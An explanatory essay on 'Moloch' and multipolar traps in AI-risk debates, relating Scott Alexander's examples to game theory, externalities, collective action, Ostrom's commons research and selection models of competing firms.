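# Competition as optimization without an optimizer in arguments about AI risk

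## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Many writers on AI risk argue that competition can push a society towards outcomes that none of its members want. On this view, a company may release an AI system it thinks is unsafe because a rival is about to release one, and a government may build weapons it would rather not have because its neighbour is building them. One name for this is a "race to the bottom", in which each party lowers a standard because its rivals have lowered theirs or may do so. People who work on AI safety often call it "Moloch", after *Meditations on Moloch*, a July 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. The novelist Charles Stross has a related idea, describing corporations as "slow AI", artificial intelligences that run on people and paperwork.

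### Alexander's essay

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god whose worshippers sacrificed children. The second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* centres on Moloch, who stands for the machinery, money, prisons and armies of modern civilization. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps a system going if everyone living under it hates it. Commentators often take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism, which Alexander thinks is a big part of the answer but not all of it.

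His first illustration builds on a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a dystopia without a dictator. A country has two rules. Every citizen must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must join in killing anyone who breaks, criticizes or fails to enforce either rule. Each citizen obeys, and would join in the killing, for fear of being killed by the others, so the rules hold without a dictator.

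Alexander borrows Ginsberg's name for the system, "Moloch", but notes that nobody thinks an ancient demon runs the world. He writes that describing the system as an agent is useful because it "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

Most of the essay concerns what Alexander calls multipolar traps, situations in which each competitor gains by sacrificing something all of them value, so that all end up worse off. In his general account, several parties competing for some X get a chance to gain more of it by giving up another value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest die out. Once all the survivors have made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead, and the value is gone. This repeats until the competitors have nothing left to sacrifice.

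Alexander gives fourteen examples. He takes the competition in the first ten to be fierce enough to eliminate anyone who holds back. In the last four, which include university education and the US Congress, the competition is weaker and leads to persistent waste rather than ruin. Three of the first ten show how widely the account applies.

The first is a fable about a few rats that land on an island full of food, where they live at leisure and make art. Within a couple of generations there are ten thousand rats, as many as the island can feed, and some of every new litter must starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging. In each generation its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats, until no rat makes art. Any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct.

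The next example is the owner of a garment sweatshop, who might like to pay his workers more. But higher wages would mean higher prices, and cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. Many of those rivals may be decent people who also want to pay more, but none of them can do so without a guarantee that the others will not undercut them.

Arms races are another example. By Alexander's figures, large countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defence, and in peacetime the money buys missiles that sit in silos. All of them would be better off if none had an army, but any country that disarmed alone would risk invasion.

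These cases have less in common than their shared name suggests. The rat population changes because death rates differ, not because of anything the rats decide. The factory owner does make decisions, under the threat of bankruptcy. In the arms race, there are few competitors, conquest is rare, and governments act mostly on forecasts of what their neighbours will do. If a rule capped military spending everywhere, those forecasts would change and so would the budgets. A rule against foraging would not help the rats unless somebody also reduced their number.

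Alexander's worry about AI comes from the step in his sequence where a chance to trade away a value "arises". New technology keeps creating such chances. He argues that it also erodes the four things that have so far limited the traps: physical limits, spare resources, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The first item on Alexander's list is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this kind of trap. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting", and they replace the prison sentences with points, where more is better. The table below uses a common choice of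 points, 3, 0, 5 and 1, and lists the first player's points before the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better for the first player in both cases, and the second can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. The result is the same for any four payoffs in the same order.

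Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can do better by changing only their own move. Yet both players would do better if they both cooperated. Neither has to be stupid or malicious to defect, or even guess correctly what the other will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs. A promise to cooperate would not help unless someone could enforce it, because each player would still gain by breaking it.

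The country of electric shocks differs from the prisoner's dilemma, although Alexander treats them as the same sort of thing. The country has two equilibria, one dreadful and one tolerable. If all its citizens stopped the shocks at the same time, none of them would have a reason to start again. They therefore need only a way to act together, whereas the prisoners need somebody to change the payoffs.

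Small changes to the prisoners' situation matter a great deal. Suppose either player can leave, which gives both of them 2 points. Each player would now gain by leaving mutual defection, so it is no longer an equilibrium. The players are trapped only if leaving would make them worse off than staying. Repetition matters too. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented that this showed little about how to play a single round. He was right, but companies and states usually meet repeatedly, so the single-round table is a poor guide to what they will do.

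It also matters for Alexander's account that neither player is eliminated, so the game ends with the same two people it began with.

### Structural risk

Policy researchers reached a similar idea. By the late 2010s, many of them divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system for a bad end, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers risks that come from how actors' incentives and relations are arranged rather than from one actor's accident or malice.

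Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, this helped to cause the war and widen it. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view, AI can change the structure, for instance if better tracking of submarines and missile launchers made states fear for their nuclear deterrents and tempted them to strike early in a crisis. Structure can also change how people build and use AI.

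Their example of the second direction is a crash in early 2018 in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

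Zwetsloot and Dafoe's central assumption is that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it is more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The Uber case supports only part of this. It shows that competitive pressure affected the engineers' decision about safety. But the team could have left the brake on, and the pedestrian would probably have lived. To show that the team's choice made no difference, one would need evidence that another team or company would soon have taken the same risk.

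*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, presents structural risk as a way of looking at any danger, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate category. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. The post also compares the avalanche to what the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls an agent-agnostic process, which continues in the same direction whichever agents carry out its steps. One reader objected to describing the Uber crash simply as an accident, since the engineers had probably realized that the car would be less safe and had chosen to put looking good first. The co-author largely agreed, and replied that harm often comes from some mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives. That seems right, so a structural explanation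 of a harm doesn't excuse the people who caused it.

### Four claims under one name

The *Moloch* entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, defines the term as the personification of forces that coerce competitors into moves that leave everyone worse off. It also calls the situation a bad Nash equilibrium. Its example is scientists who must spend ever more time on grant applications to keep up with their peers, and it adds that a scientist who refused would soon lose their place to one who did not. Within a few lines, the entry describes Moloch as a coercive force, a game and a process of replacement. Other uses are even looser. The Future of Life Institute's *Visualizing Moloch*, a podcast episode of September 2026, applies the name to the AI race as a whole. Two computer scientists took the name from Alexander for a 2025 paper on language models that compete for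 audiences, according to Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*.

The framings run together at least four claims. They need different evidence, and each has its own test in what follows.

**(a) Individually sensible moves add up to a bad result.** The prisoner's dilemma proves that this can happen. Whether it happens in a given industry depends on what the competitors actually stand to gain and lose. People with a practical aim often need only this modest claim. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the companies that train the most capable AI models wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. This request makes sense if the payoffs are bad and governments can change them, but it would make much less sense if the signatories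 thought the outcome was fixed.

**(b) Competitors who refuse to make those moves lose their place to others who make them.** This is a claim about a population over time, and the rats are its pure case. It requires competitors to differ in ways that decide who grows and who fails. Standards can also fall without anyone being replaced. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a race to the bottom in which the more conscientious actors adjust their attitudes downwards to keep up. The distinction matters for anyone inside a competing company, because if those who refuse are replaced, refusing changes who does the harm and perhaps nothing else. But a credible refusal might change what other companies expect if they are merely adjusting to what they expect of each other.

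**(c) The process has a direction, towards competitiveness.** This goes well beyond the first claim, because a single bad outcome has no direction. Alexander compares incentives to terrain and institutions to a river, whose course one can predict from the land before any water flows. If "competitive" means only "whatever won", the claim is true of every contest and predicts nothing, so its defenders have to say beforehand which traits will spread and which values will go. They also have to account for competition that has good effects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that rivalry between firms drives down costs, and that rivalry in science and culture favours the truest or most useful ideas. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, warns that the pursuit of profit can draw developers into a race to the bottom and so make AI more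 dangerous. He also says that his company has tried to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, though he now thinks it needs limits on the pace of development as well. He is not a neutral judge of how well that has gone, but if such a race is possible at all, the direction of competition depends partly on what customers, laws and rivals reward.

**(d) The process pursues that direction as an agent would.** Alexander disowns this claim near the start of his essay, but towards the end he writes that Moloch and the other present rulers of the universe want humanity dead, and a reader could easily forget the disclaimer. The language may be only a figure of speech, but the claim would matter in practice if it were literally true. A river reaches the sea without seeking it, and someone who regrades the land can send it elsewhere. An opponent who wanted to reach the sea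 would respond to the new ground by looking for another way down. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because water behind a dam also rises until it spills over the lowest point. Deciding which of them competition resembles requires a definition of pursuing a goal that does not depend on how purposeful the behaviour looks.

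## Reducing the traps to externalities, public goods and collective action

Claim (a), that individually sensible moves can add up to a bad result, is an old one in economics. A week after Alexander published his essay, the researcher Stuart Armstrong posted a commentary on LessWrong, where readers debated what Alexander had added. One commenter, Lumifer, thought the essay was missing the word "externalities". An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and is not included in the price the actor faces. Armstrong replied that Alexander's idea was broader. In one of Alexander's examples, coffee plantations use a pesticide that makes their customers ill without the customers knowing. That cost falls on the buyers, who are parties to the trade, so the problem is hidden information rather than an externality.

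The economist Robert Frank uses the term "positional arms race" for contests in which everyone makes a sacrifice and ends up with the same rank as before. His examples include universities that bid against each other for whatever raises their place in the rankings. Another reader wrongly believed that economists had no name for such contests and found this surprising.

Lumifer came to doubt that Alexander was describing a single thing, and this seems justified. Economists and game theorists had already described nearly every item on Alexander's list, but under several headings, partly because the problems have different solutions. His story about fish farms is the closest to a textbook example, and readers can check its numbers.

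### The fish farms

The story comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which Alexander reposted in 2017 with a warning that it no longer fully reflected his views. He first wrote it in 2010, according to *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a reply by the blogger Artir.

A thousand identical fish farms, each owned by a different company, share a lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them makes any money. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month.

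If *k* farms have no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars.

| Farms without a filter | Profit of a farm without one | Profit of a farm with one | Total for the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

Alexander's figures are consistent. In his example, an owner called Steve disconnects his filter first and earns $999, after which others copy him. Once 400 farms have disconnected, Steve earns $600, less than the $700 he earned when everyone filtered. His earnings first fall below $700 when the 301st farm disconnects.

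An owner who disconnects saves $300 a month and loses $1 to his own waste. He gains $299 whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. His decision also costs the other 999 farms $1 each. That $999 is the externality. After subtracting his gain, the farms together lose $700 a month for each owner who disconnects.

Steve then persuades everyone except Mike to sign a pact to use filters. Mike keeps polluting and earns $999 until the others start to copy him. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't use a filter. A modest fine would work just as well. Any charge above $299 a month would make disconnecting a filter unprofitable, and if the owners believed it would be enforced, nobody would have to pay it.

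### Five accounts of the cure

The economist Arthur Cecil Pigou proposed charges of this kind in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an action does to others, which on this lake would be $999. Here it has the same effect as a charge of $300, because every farm has the same costs. Suppose instead that one farm needs a $500 filter and another needs a $1,200 one. The first should install it, since $500 prevents $1,000 of damage, but with a $300 charge its owner would save money by polluting. The second should keep polluting and pay the charge. A charge of $999 leads both owners to the right choice without the tax collector knowing what any filter costs. The collector does have to know how much damage the waste does, which on a real lake would have to be estimated.

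Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), asked why the people affected don't make a deal. If their rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, they will agree on whatever produces the most in total, and the law only decides who pays whom. But bargaining does cost something, and Coase's contribution was to direct attention to those costs. A thousand owners will find it much harder to reach a deal than two.

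Alexander says he chose fish farming as an example because privatization would not help, since waste drifts across any boundary. That is true if the lake is divided into parcels, but a single owner of the whole lake could require filters in every lease and would profit from it. Alexander would probably call this owner a government in all but name, since he says the same of a private town whose residents must agree to rules against keeping wasps.

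Artir's more direct answer is a contract that takes effect only if all thousand owners sign, and that a court then enforces. Mike can no longer earn $999 by staying out, because his refusal would cancel the contract and leave him with nothing. Signing gets him $700. This repairs the pact in Alexander's story, but only if every owner signs. If each owner has one chance in a thousand of refusing or failing to respond, all of them will sign only about 37% of the time. An owner who sees that the others need his signature can also demand money for it, a problem that Artir acknowledges and leaves largely to the courts. Lowering the threshold to 900 signatures would make the contract more likely to take effect, but the hundred owners who stayed out would then earn $900 each and the signatories $600, so every owner would want to be among those who stayed out.

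Bargaining can sometimes work among many parties. Black, Dalton and colleagues (2014) argue that Coase's approach remains useful even when pollution comes from many scattered sources. Their example is New York City's 1997 agreement over the upstate watersheds that supply its drinking water. The city negotiated under pressure from the Environmental Protection Agency, which had ordered it to filter its water nearly a decade earlier.

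Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why group size matters so much in providing public goods. These are goods, such as national defence, that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish. A large group may face a collective action problem, in which its members badly want such a good but do not get it because each gains by leaving the contribution to others.

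In the lake example, a small change in group size can determine whether farms use filters. If one farm's waste still does $1,000 of total damage but only three farms share it, each polluter bears $333 of the damage it causes and voluntarily installs a $300 filter. With four farms, each bears only $250 and doesn't use a filter. Olson thought that large groups need either coercion or some private reward for those who contribute.

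Alexander gives a good example of what happens without either. A company has a million customers who each pay it $100 a year, and it does something appalling that earns it an extra $10 million. A customer who switches to its rival pays $50 more and costs the company $100. The company loses more than it gained only if more than 100,000 customers join the boycott, and if that many are going to join anyway, no single customer is needed.

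*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin 1968) gives the best-known example of the problem, a pasture open to all, which Hardin took from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds, which Hardin writes as +1. The loss from the animal's overgrazing is −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so each of them keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. (With these numbers, the group breaks even. Ruin requires each extra animal to destroy more than it brings in, as it will once the pasture is overcrowded.) Hardin treats pollution as the same problem in reverse, because people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. Air and water can't be fenced, so he recommends laws and taxes, or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

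Hardin's main subject was human population, and he argued that only giving up the freedom to have children could prevent disaster. In most rich countries, women now have fewer than two children on average, mostly without being forced to. Hardin had assumed that people would want large families whatever their circumstances, and his arithmetic could not test that assumption.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied how people who share a resource behave. She distinguished public goods from common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater, where it is hard to keep people out but whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. In laboratory experiments, anonymous strangers who could not communicate took too much, much as the theory predicts. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more, even though nobody could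 enforce what they said. Standard game theory predicts that such talk makes no difference. Her group's studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also contradicted the belief that governments always manage resources better than the users do.

In the arrangements that lasted, it was clear who could use the resource, the users had a say in the rules, someone accountable to them monitored use, and penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. Some of this is coercion without a state. The fishers of Port Lameron Harbour in Nova Scotia, for instance, treated eleven miles of coast as their own and defended it against outsiders. Ostrom's findings refute the idea that commons always end in ruin, but they give less reason for optimism where users cannot see what the others are doing or keep newcomers out.

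### Sorting Alexander's examples

Pollution and overgrazing cover only part of Alexander's list. The table sorts most of his examples by what keeps the bad outcome in place.

| Type of problem | Why the bad outcome lasts | Examples from Alexander | What a cure needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays whatever the others do | The two prisoners, sweatshop owners, governments that cut taxes to attract business | Enforcement that changes the payoffs |
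| Common resource | Each user gets all of the gain and a fraction of the damage | The fish farms, the rats' dwindling store of nuts | Charges, quotas or users' own rules, usually with a limit on entry |
| Contest for rank | One contestant can rise only if another falls | Arms races, families bidding for houses near good schools, college degrees | A cap on effort that binds everyone, or a smaller prize |
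| Assurance game, or stag hunt | Nobody wants to move first | Scientists who would use better statistics if others did | Reassurance that the others will move too |
| Self-enforcing bad norm | People punish offenders for fear of punishment themselves | The country of electric shocks | A way to learn what others think and to stop together |
| Population pressure | Some types multiply faster, with no choice involved | The rats that give up art, cancer | A limit on numbers or on reproduction |

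The boundaries are rough, and some cases don't fit neatly into any row. For example, Alexander says that nobody favours corporate welfare in principle, but Artir points out that the companies that receive it and many of their employees do. Olson's theory explains why they tend to get their way. A few companies with a lot to gain will organize, while millions of taxpayers who each lose a few dollars will not.

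In a contest for rank, the prize may stay the same however much the contestants spend. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled such contests as lotteries in which each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. Two equal rivals for a $100 prize will each spend $25. Ten will spend $9 each, so together they use up $90 to win $100. If all ten halved their spending, each would have the same chance as before, but anyone who cut back alone would be less likely to win. The dollar auction, another of Alexander's examples, is harsher because the runner-up also has to pay and so has a reason to keep bidding past a dollar. Artir's remedy is to explain the rules before anybody bids, which suggests that much of the overbidding comes from not understanding them.

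The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if they both go after it. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare, which either can catch alone, is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who thinks the other is more than 75% likely to hunt the stag should hunt it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting even if the other is certain to cooperate.

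It can be hard to tell which of these games people are in, because both can produce the same behaviour. Two governments that would each disarm if the other did will build missiles as long as they distrust each other, and so will two governments that each hope to be the only one armed. Inspectors could end the first arms race by showing each side what the other is doing, but ending the second would also require penalties. The same question applies to the request in *Pacing the Frontier* for tools to slow AI development. If developers and governments would willingly slow down together, tools for checking on each other may be most of what they need.

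The country of electric shocks resembles the stag hunt, except that its citizens punish anyone who tries to leave the bad equilibrium. Artir thinks the arrangement would break down through private conversation. Someone would tell their family that the rules are absurd, the family would agree and not kill them, and the idea would spread from one circle of friends to the next. This works only if nobody informs, so it depends on how much people trust their friends, which the example leaves out. But it shows that conversation might undo a bad norm.

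Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is mainly interested in situations with a better equilibrium that nobody can reach alone. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) he imagines a classified-ads site that everyone would prefer to Craigslist, but buyers and sellers stay on Craigslist because the other group is there. He finds this more frustrating than a prisoner's dilemma because the better outcome would be stable if people could reach it.

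His main example is a formula that hospitals used for decades to feed some newborn babies intravenously. Its fat came from soybean oil, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. In a trial he cites, 37% of the babies who continued on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, against 9% of those who switched to fish oil. He traces the delay in switching to several separate faults. Nobody who could have run a large trial stood to gain much from it, few parents or doctors could judge the evidence, journals and universities rewarded other kinds of research, and US rules kept the fish oil formula out of most hospitals.

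Yudkowsky groups such failures under three headings: decision-makers who do not benefit from their decisions, information that people cannot pass on credibly, and equilibria that are worse than other equilibria. The first two do not require competition. He also connects them, treating occupational licensing as an instance of regulatory capture, then of a commons problem, then of a coordination problem. Each step is plausible, but calling the problem a "coordination problem" gives much less guidance on what to do than calling it a "licensing rule". In 2018 the US regulator approved the fish-oil product for children with this kind of liver disease. It did not need journals, universities and doctors all to change at once, so at least that part of the trap was a rule that one agency could alter.

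### Who counts as "everyone"

A multipolar trap is supposed to leave all the competitors worse off. Market competition can do this while leaving almost nobody else worse off.

Suppose two shops sell an identical product that costs them $6. If both charge $10, they split a hundred customers evenly and make $200 each. If one cuts its price to $9, it gets all the customers and makes $300, while the other makes nothing. If both charge $9, they make $150 each. The shops are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers save the $100 that the shops lose. If the lower price also brings in people who would not have paid $10, there is a further gain.

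On the lake, by contrast, when one farm's waste costs another a dollar, nobody receives that dollar. Economists therefore distinguish real external costs from pecuniary externalities, which are losses that reach people only through prices. A bakery that loses half its customers to a better bakery has suffered a real misfortune, but its loss does not by itself show that resources are being wasted. If every seller could veto competition that hurt it, customers would pay for the protection.

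There are exceptions when people cannot insure themselves or borrow freely. A fall in prices can then do harm that buyers' gains don't make up for, as when falling house prices cut off credit to families who could have repaid it. Efficiency is also a narrow standard, because it ignores that a garment worker may need the money far more than the person buying the shirt.

Alexander's sweatshop mixes several of these effects. When an owner holds wages down and passes the saving on, money moves from workers to customers, and one may well object that this is unjust. If he hides that the building is unsafe, the problem is a lack of information, and if he empties dye into a river, people downstream bear a real external cost. These may feel like the same trap to him, since paying more, telling the truth and treating the dye would all raise his costs, but a law against dumping dye would not raise wages.

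It also follows that escaping a trap is not always good. A cartel is a group of sellers who have solved their prisoner's dilemma, and most rich countries forbid cartels because the solution comes at the buyers' expense. Armstrong made a related point to Lumifer, that firms shed whatever is superfluous in order to stay competitive and that economists generally approve.

The effects of competition among AI developers therefore depend on how they compete. A price war mostly benefits their users. If they compete by skipping safety tests, and an accident would hurt people who never bought anything from them, the harm is much more like the waste in the lake.

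### How selfish people would have to be

Artir's broader objection is that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish. Artir argues that assuming they are 95% selfish instead would solve many of the problems Alexander describes. He notes that people often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, including actual prisoners in one experiment, and that they care about their families, fairness and what others think of them.

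In the lake example, suppose an owner values a dollar of another farm's profit at five cents. Disconnecting his filter still gains him $299, and the $999 it costs the others counts as only about $50 to him, so he disconnects it. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents before he kept the filter. One such owner in twenty would not help much, since the other 950 farms would still pollute.

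A little goodwill might do more at an earlier stage. Someone has to draft the contract, people have to come to the meetings, and neighbours have to be willing to report a broken filter when they could stay out of it. Each is a small sacrifice for a common benefit, and a five per cent concern for others could be enough to motivate it. Ostrom's experiments suggest the same, since talking helped even when nobody could enforce a promise. So Artir is probably right that Alexander underestimates how often people escape these traps. But they escape through rules and monitoring, and goodwill alone would not clean the lake.

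### What the reduction leaves out

Economists described the separate mechanisms behind claim (a) long before Alexander gave them a common name. But some of what worries him falls outside the theory of externalities, or at least outside its usual presentation.

An analysis like the one of the lake starts with a fixed list of things people can do. Alexander worries that technology keeps lengthening the list. Nobody could fill the atmosphere with industrial smoke before steam engines. Hardin made part of this point when he concluded that the same act can be harmless in one state of the world and intolerable in another. His example was his grandfather's saying that flowing water purifies itself every ten miles, which was nearly true while few people lived along the rivers.

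But inventions also remove traps. If a filter cost less than a dollar, every owner on the lake would install one out of self-interest. Pittsburgh's campaigners fought coal smoke for decades with little success, and the air cleared after the Second World War, when the city began to enforce smoke controls and natural gas gave households a convenient substitute for coal. Alexander's argument therefore works only if technology creates opportunities to do harm faster than remedies arrive. Part of his case could be that remedies come late, because a government can tax a harm only after somebody has recognized it. A lake may recover from the delay, but many writers on AI risk worry about permanent harms.

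The enforcer has incentives too. Each fish farm earns nothing without filters and $700 a month with them, so Steve, as King of the Lake, could demand $699 a month from each of the other 999 owners and still leave them a dollar a month better off than before. The water would be clean and the outcome efficient, but Steve would collect $698,301 a month, nearly all of the benefit.

Hardin recognized this problem and asked who would watch the watchers, but he mostly left it as a challenge for others. In 1969 the political scientist Beryl Crowe took it up, describing a typical life cycle in which a public outcry leads to a new agency, the public loses interest, and the regulated industry gradually takes the agency over, until even its staff come from that industry. Alexander's essay makes a similar point about governments. Economists study the problem under the name of public choice, but people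 tend to overlook it when they say that an externality "justifies" regulation.

Canada's northern cod collapsed even though the government had been setting quotas since the 1970s. Its scientists overestimated the stock, and ministers who feared for jobs in the fishing towns were slow to cut the catch. By 1992 so few cod remained that they closed the fishery. *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* instead blames the collapse on resistance to government quotas. Sightline, a research group in Seattle, describes an alternative in which fishers own firmly enforced rights to a share of the catch. A healthier stock makes their shares more valuable, so they have a reason to conserve it and monitor their neighbours. Sightline adds that a National Research Council study found that such schemes do not solve every problem.

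The lake also has the same thousand owners throughout, just as the prisoner's dilemma has the same two prisoners. The outcome changes if farms can go bankrupt. Once 701 owners have disconnected their filters, the remaining 299 each lose a dollar a month, while the polluters still make $299 each. If nobody changed course after that, the farms with filters would eventually close, leaving only polluters on the lake, even though none of the surviving owners had made a new decision.

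Hardin drew the general conclusion decades before Alexander's example of the rats. He argued that an appeal to conscience works on people who have one, and that if they then leave fewer descendants than people who ignore it, conscience will slowly disappear. He thought this would happen whether parents passed the trait on through genes or upbringing. On the lake, a tax on waste would protect the owners with filters whether or not farms could go bankrupt. An appeal to conscience would be riskier if farms could go bankrupt, because the owners who listened would be the first to fail.

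## How competition changes a population: selection, imitation and anticipation

Competition can make an industry careless even if no firm goes bankrupt. Suppose that testing is expensive and only some firms test their products thoroughly. The careless firms may grow faster and take over the market, even if no firm changes its practice. This is selection, in which the make-up of a population changes because some types survive or grow more than others. Managers of careful firms may also imitate rivals they see prospering, or anticipate losing customers and stop testing before they have lost any.

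Claim (b), that competitors who refuse to make a sacrifice lose their place to others who make it, describes only selection. Selection is the only one of these channels that works without anyone aiming at competitiveness. A firm might skip its tests because the founder is lazy, and it would still outgrow its rivals if tests cost more than they bring in. The economist Armen Alchian (1950) called this "environmental adoption" and compared it to a plant that grows towards the sunny side of a building only because the leaves that happen to be in the light grow faster. He distinguished it from imitation and trial and error, in which people do pursue profits.

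Imitation and anticipation both depend on someone's judgement of what brings success, which can be wrong. A manager may copy a rival's lack of testing when the rival succeeded because of a better product. Anticipation doesn't require any rival to have gained anything. The Uber engineers who switched off their car's emergency brake feared comparison with competitors' cars at a time when self-driving cars had hardly any paying customers. So standards can fall even in a market where careful firms would have done well.

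Allan Dafoe, who helped to introduce the structural perspective on AI risk and now works at Google DeepMind, thinks anticipation has played a large part in history. In a February 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that once one group gains an advantage from a new technology, others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Wars are rare, so much of this pressure works through people who have internalised the threat. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he takes from the history of aviation. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building one plane after another to see which ones crash.

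The theory is hard to test because, as Dafoe accepts, when people act on an internalised threat, one could equally say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness is driving them. He therefore chose a case in which the outside threat was obvious, that of Japan. Its Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakters together and paid them not to make guns. (Dafoe exaggerates when he says that Japan lost the technology, since villagers kept matchlocks for hunting.) This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

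No foreign power had conquered Japan. Its people saw what might happen and changed course, and the old rulers lost power at home. So even in Dafoe's clearest example, competition between states worked mainly through anticipation. *Technological Change and the International System* uses more than 90,000 observations of how countries adopted twenty technologies over two centuries, and the same is probably true of most of this evidence. States adopt new technology under competitive pressure, usually without any state being eliminated.

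### Selection by itself

Suppose an industry consists of firms of equal size. Half are careful and stay the same size each round, while the other half are careless and grow by 5%. After one round, the industry has grown by 2.5%, and the careful firms' share has fallen from 50% to 0.5 ÷ 1.025, or 48.8%.

The general rule is the replicator equation, given here for separate rounds:

Δ*q* = *q*(*w* − 1)

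*q* is the share of the industry that one type of firm holds, and Δ*q* is the change in that share over one round. *w*, which biologists call relative fitness, is the type's growth factor divided by the industry average. For the careful firms, *w* is 1.00 ÷ 1.025, or 0.976, so their share changes by 0.5 × (0.976 − 1), a fall of 1.2 percentage points.

The ratio of careless to careful business rises by 5% each round. Starting from equal shares, it reaches nine to one after about 45 rounds, when the careful share is 10%. Another 45 rounds would bring that share down to 1.2%. If a round is a year, most of the managers who were there at the start will have retired before the careful share reaches 10%.

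The careful firms in this example never shrink. After 45 rounds they do as much business as at the start, while the careless firms have become nine times as large. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) distinguishes two ways a type can be outcompeted. It may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive indefinitely as a declining fraction of the whole. If total demand were fixed, the careful firms would have to shrink by four-fifths to reach a 10% share, and some of them would presumably close. Whether they survive matters a great deal to someone who wants to buy from a careful firm, but less to someone a careless firm might injure.

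Selection also depends only on relative growth. Suppose the careful firms do something that makes every firm in the industry grow 10% more than it otherwise would. The growth factors become 1.10 and 1.155, and the careful firms' share still falls to 48.8%. If one AI developer's research prevented an accident that would have led governments to close the whole industry, its rivals would gain as much as it did, so the research would not increase its market share.

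### When firms change their ways

The replicator equation assumes that careful firms stay careful and careless ones stay careless. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published a more general equation in 1970 that drops this assumption:

Δ*E*(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + *E*(*w*Δ*z*)

The variable *z* is a firm's conduct, which is 1 if the firm is careful and 0 if it is careless. *E* is an average over all firms, weighted by their size at the start of the round, so *E*(*z*) is the careful share and Δ*E*(*z*) is its change. *w* is each firm's relative growth, as before. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of growth and conduct, which is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their averages. It is negative if careful firms grow more slowly than careless ones. Δ*z* is the change in a firm's own conduct, which is 1 for a careless firm that turns careful, −1 for the reverse,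 and 0 for a firm that doesn't change.

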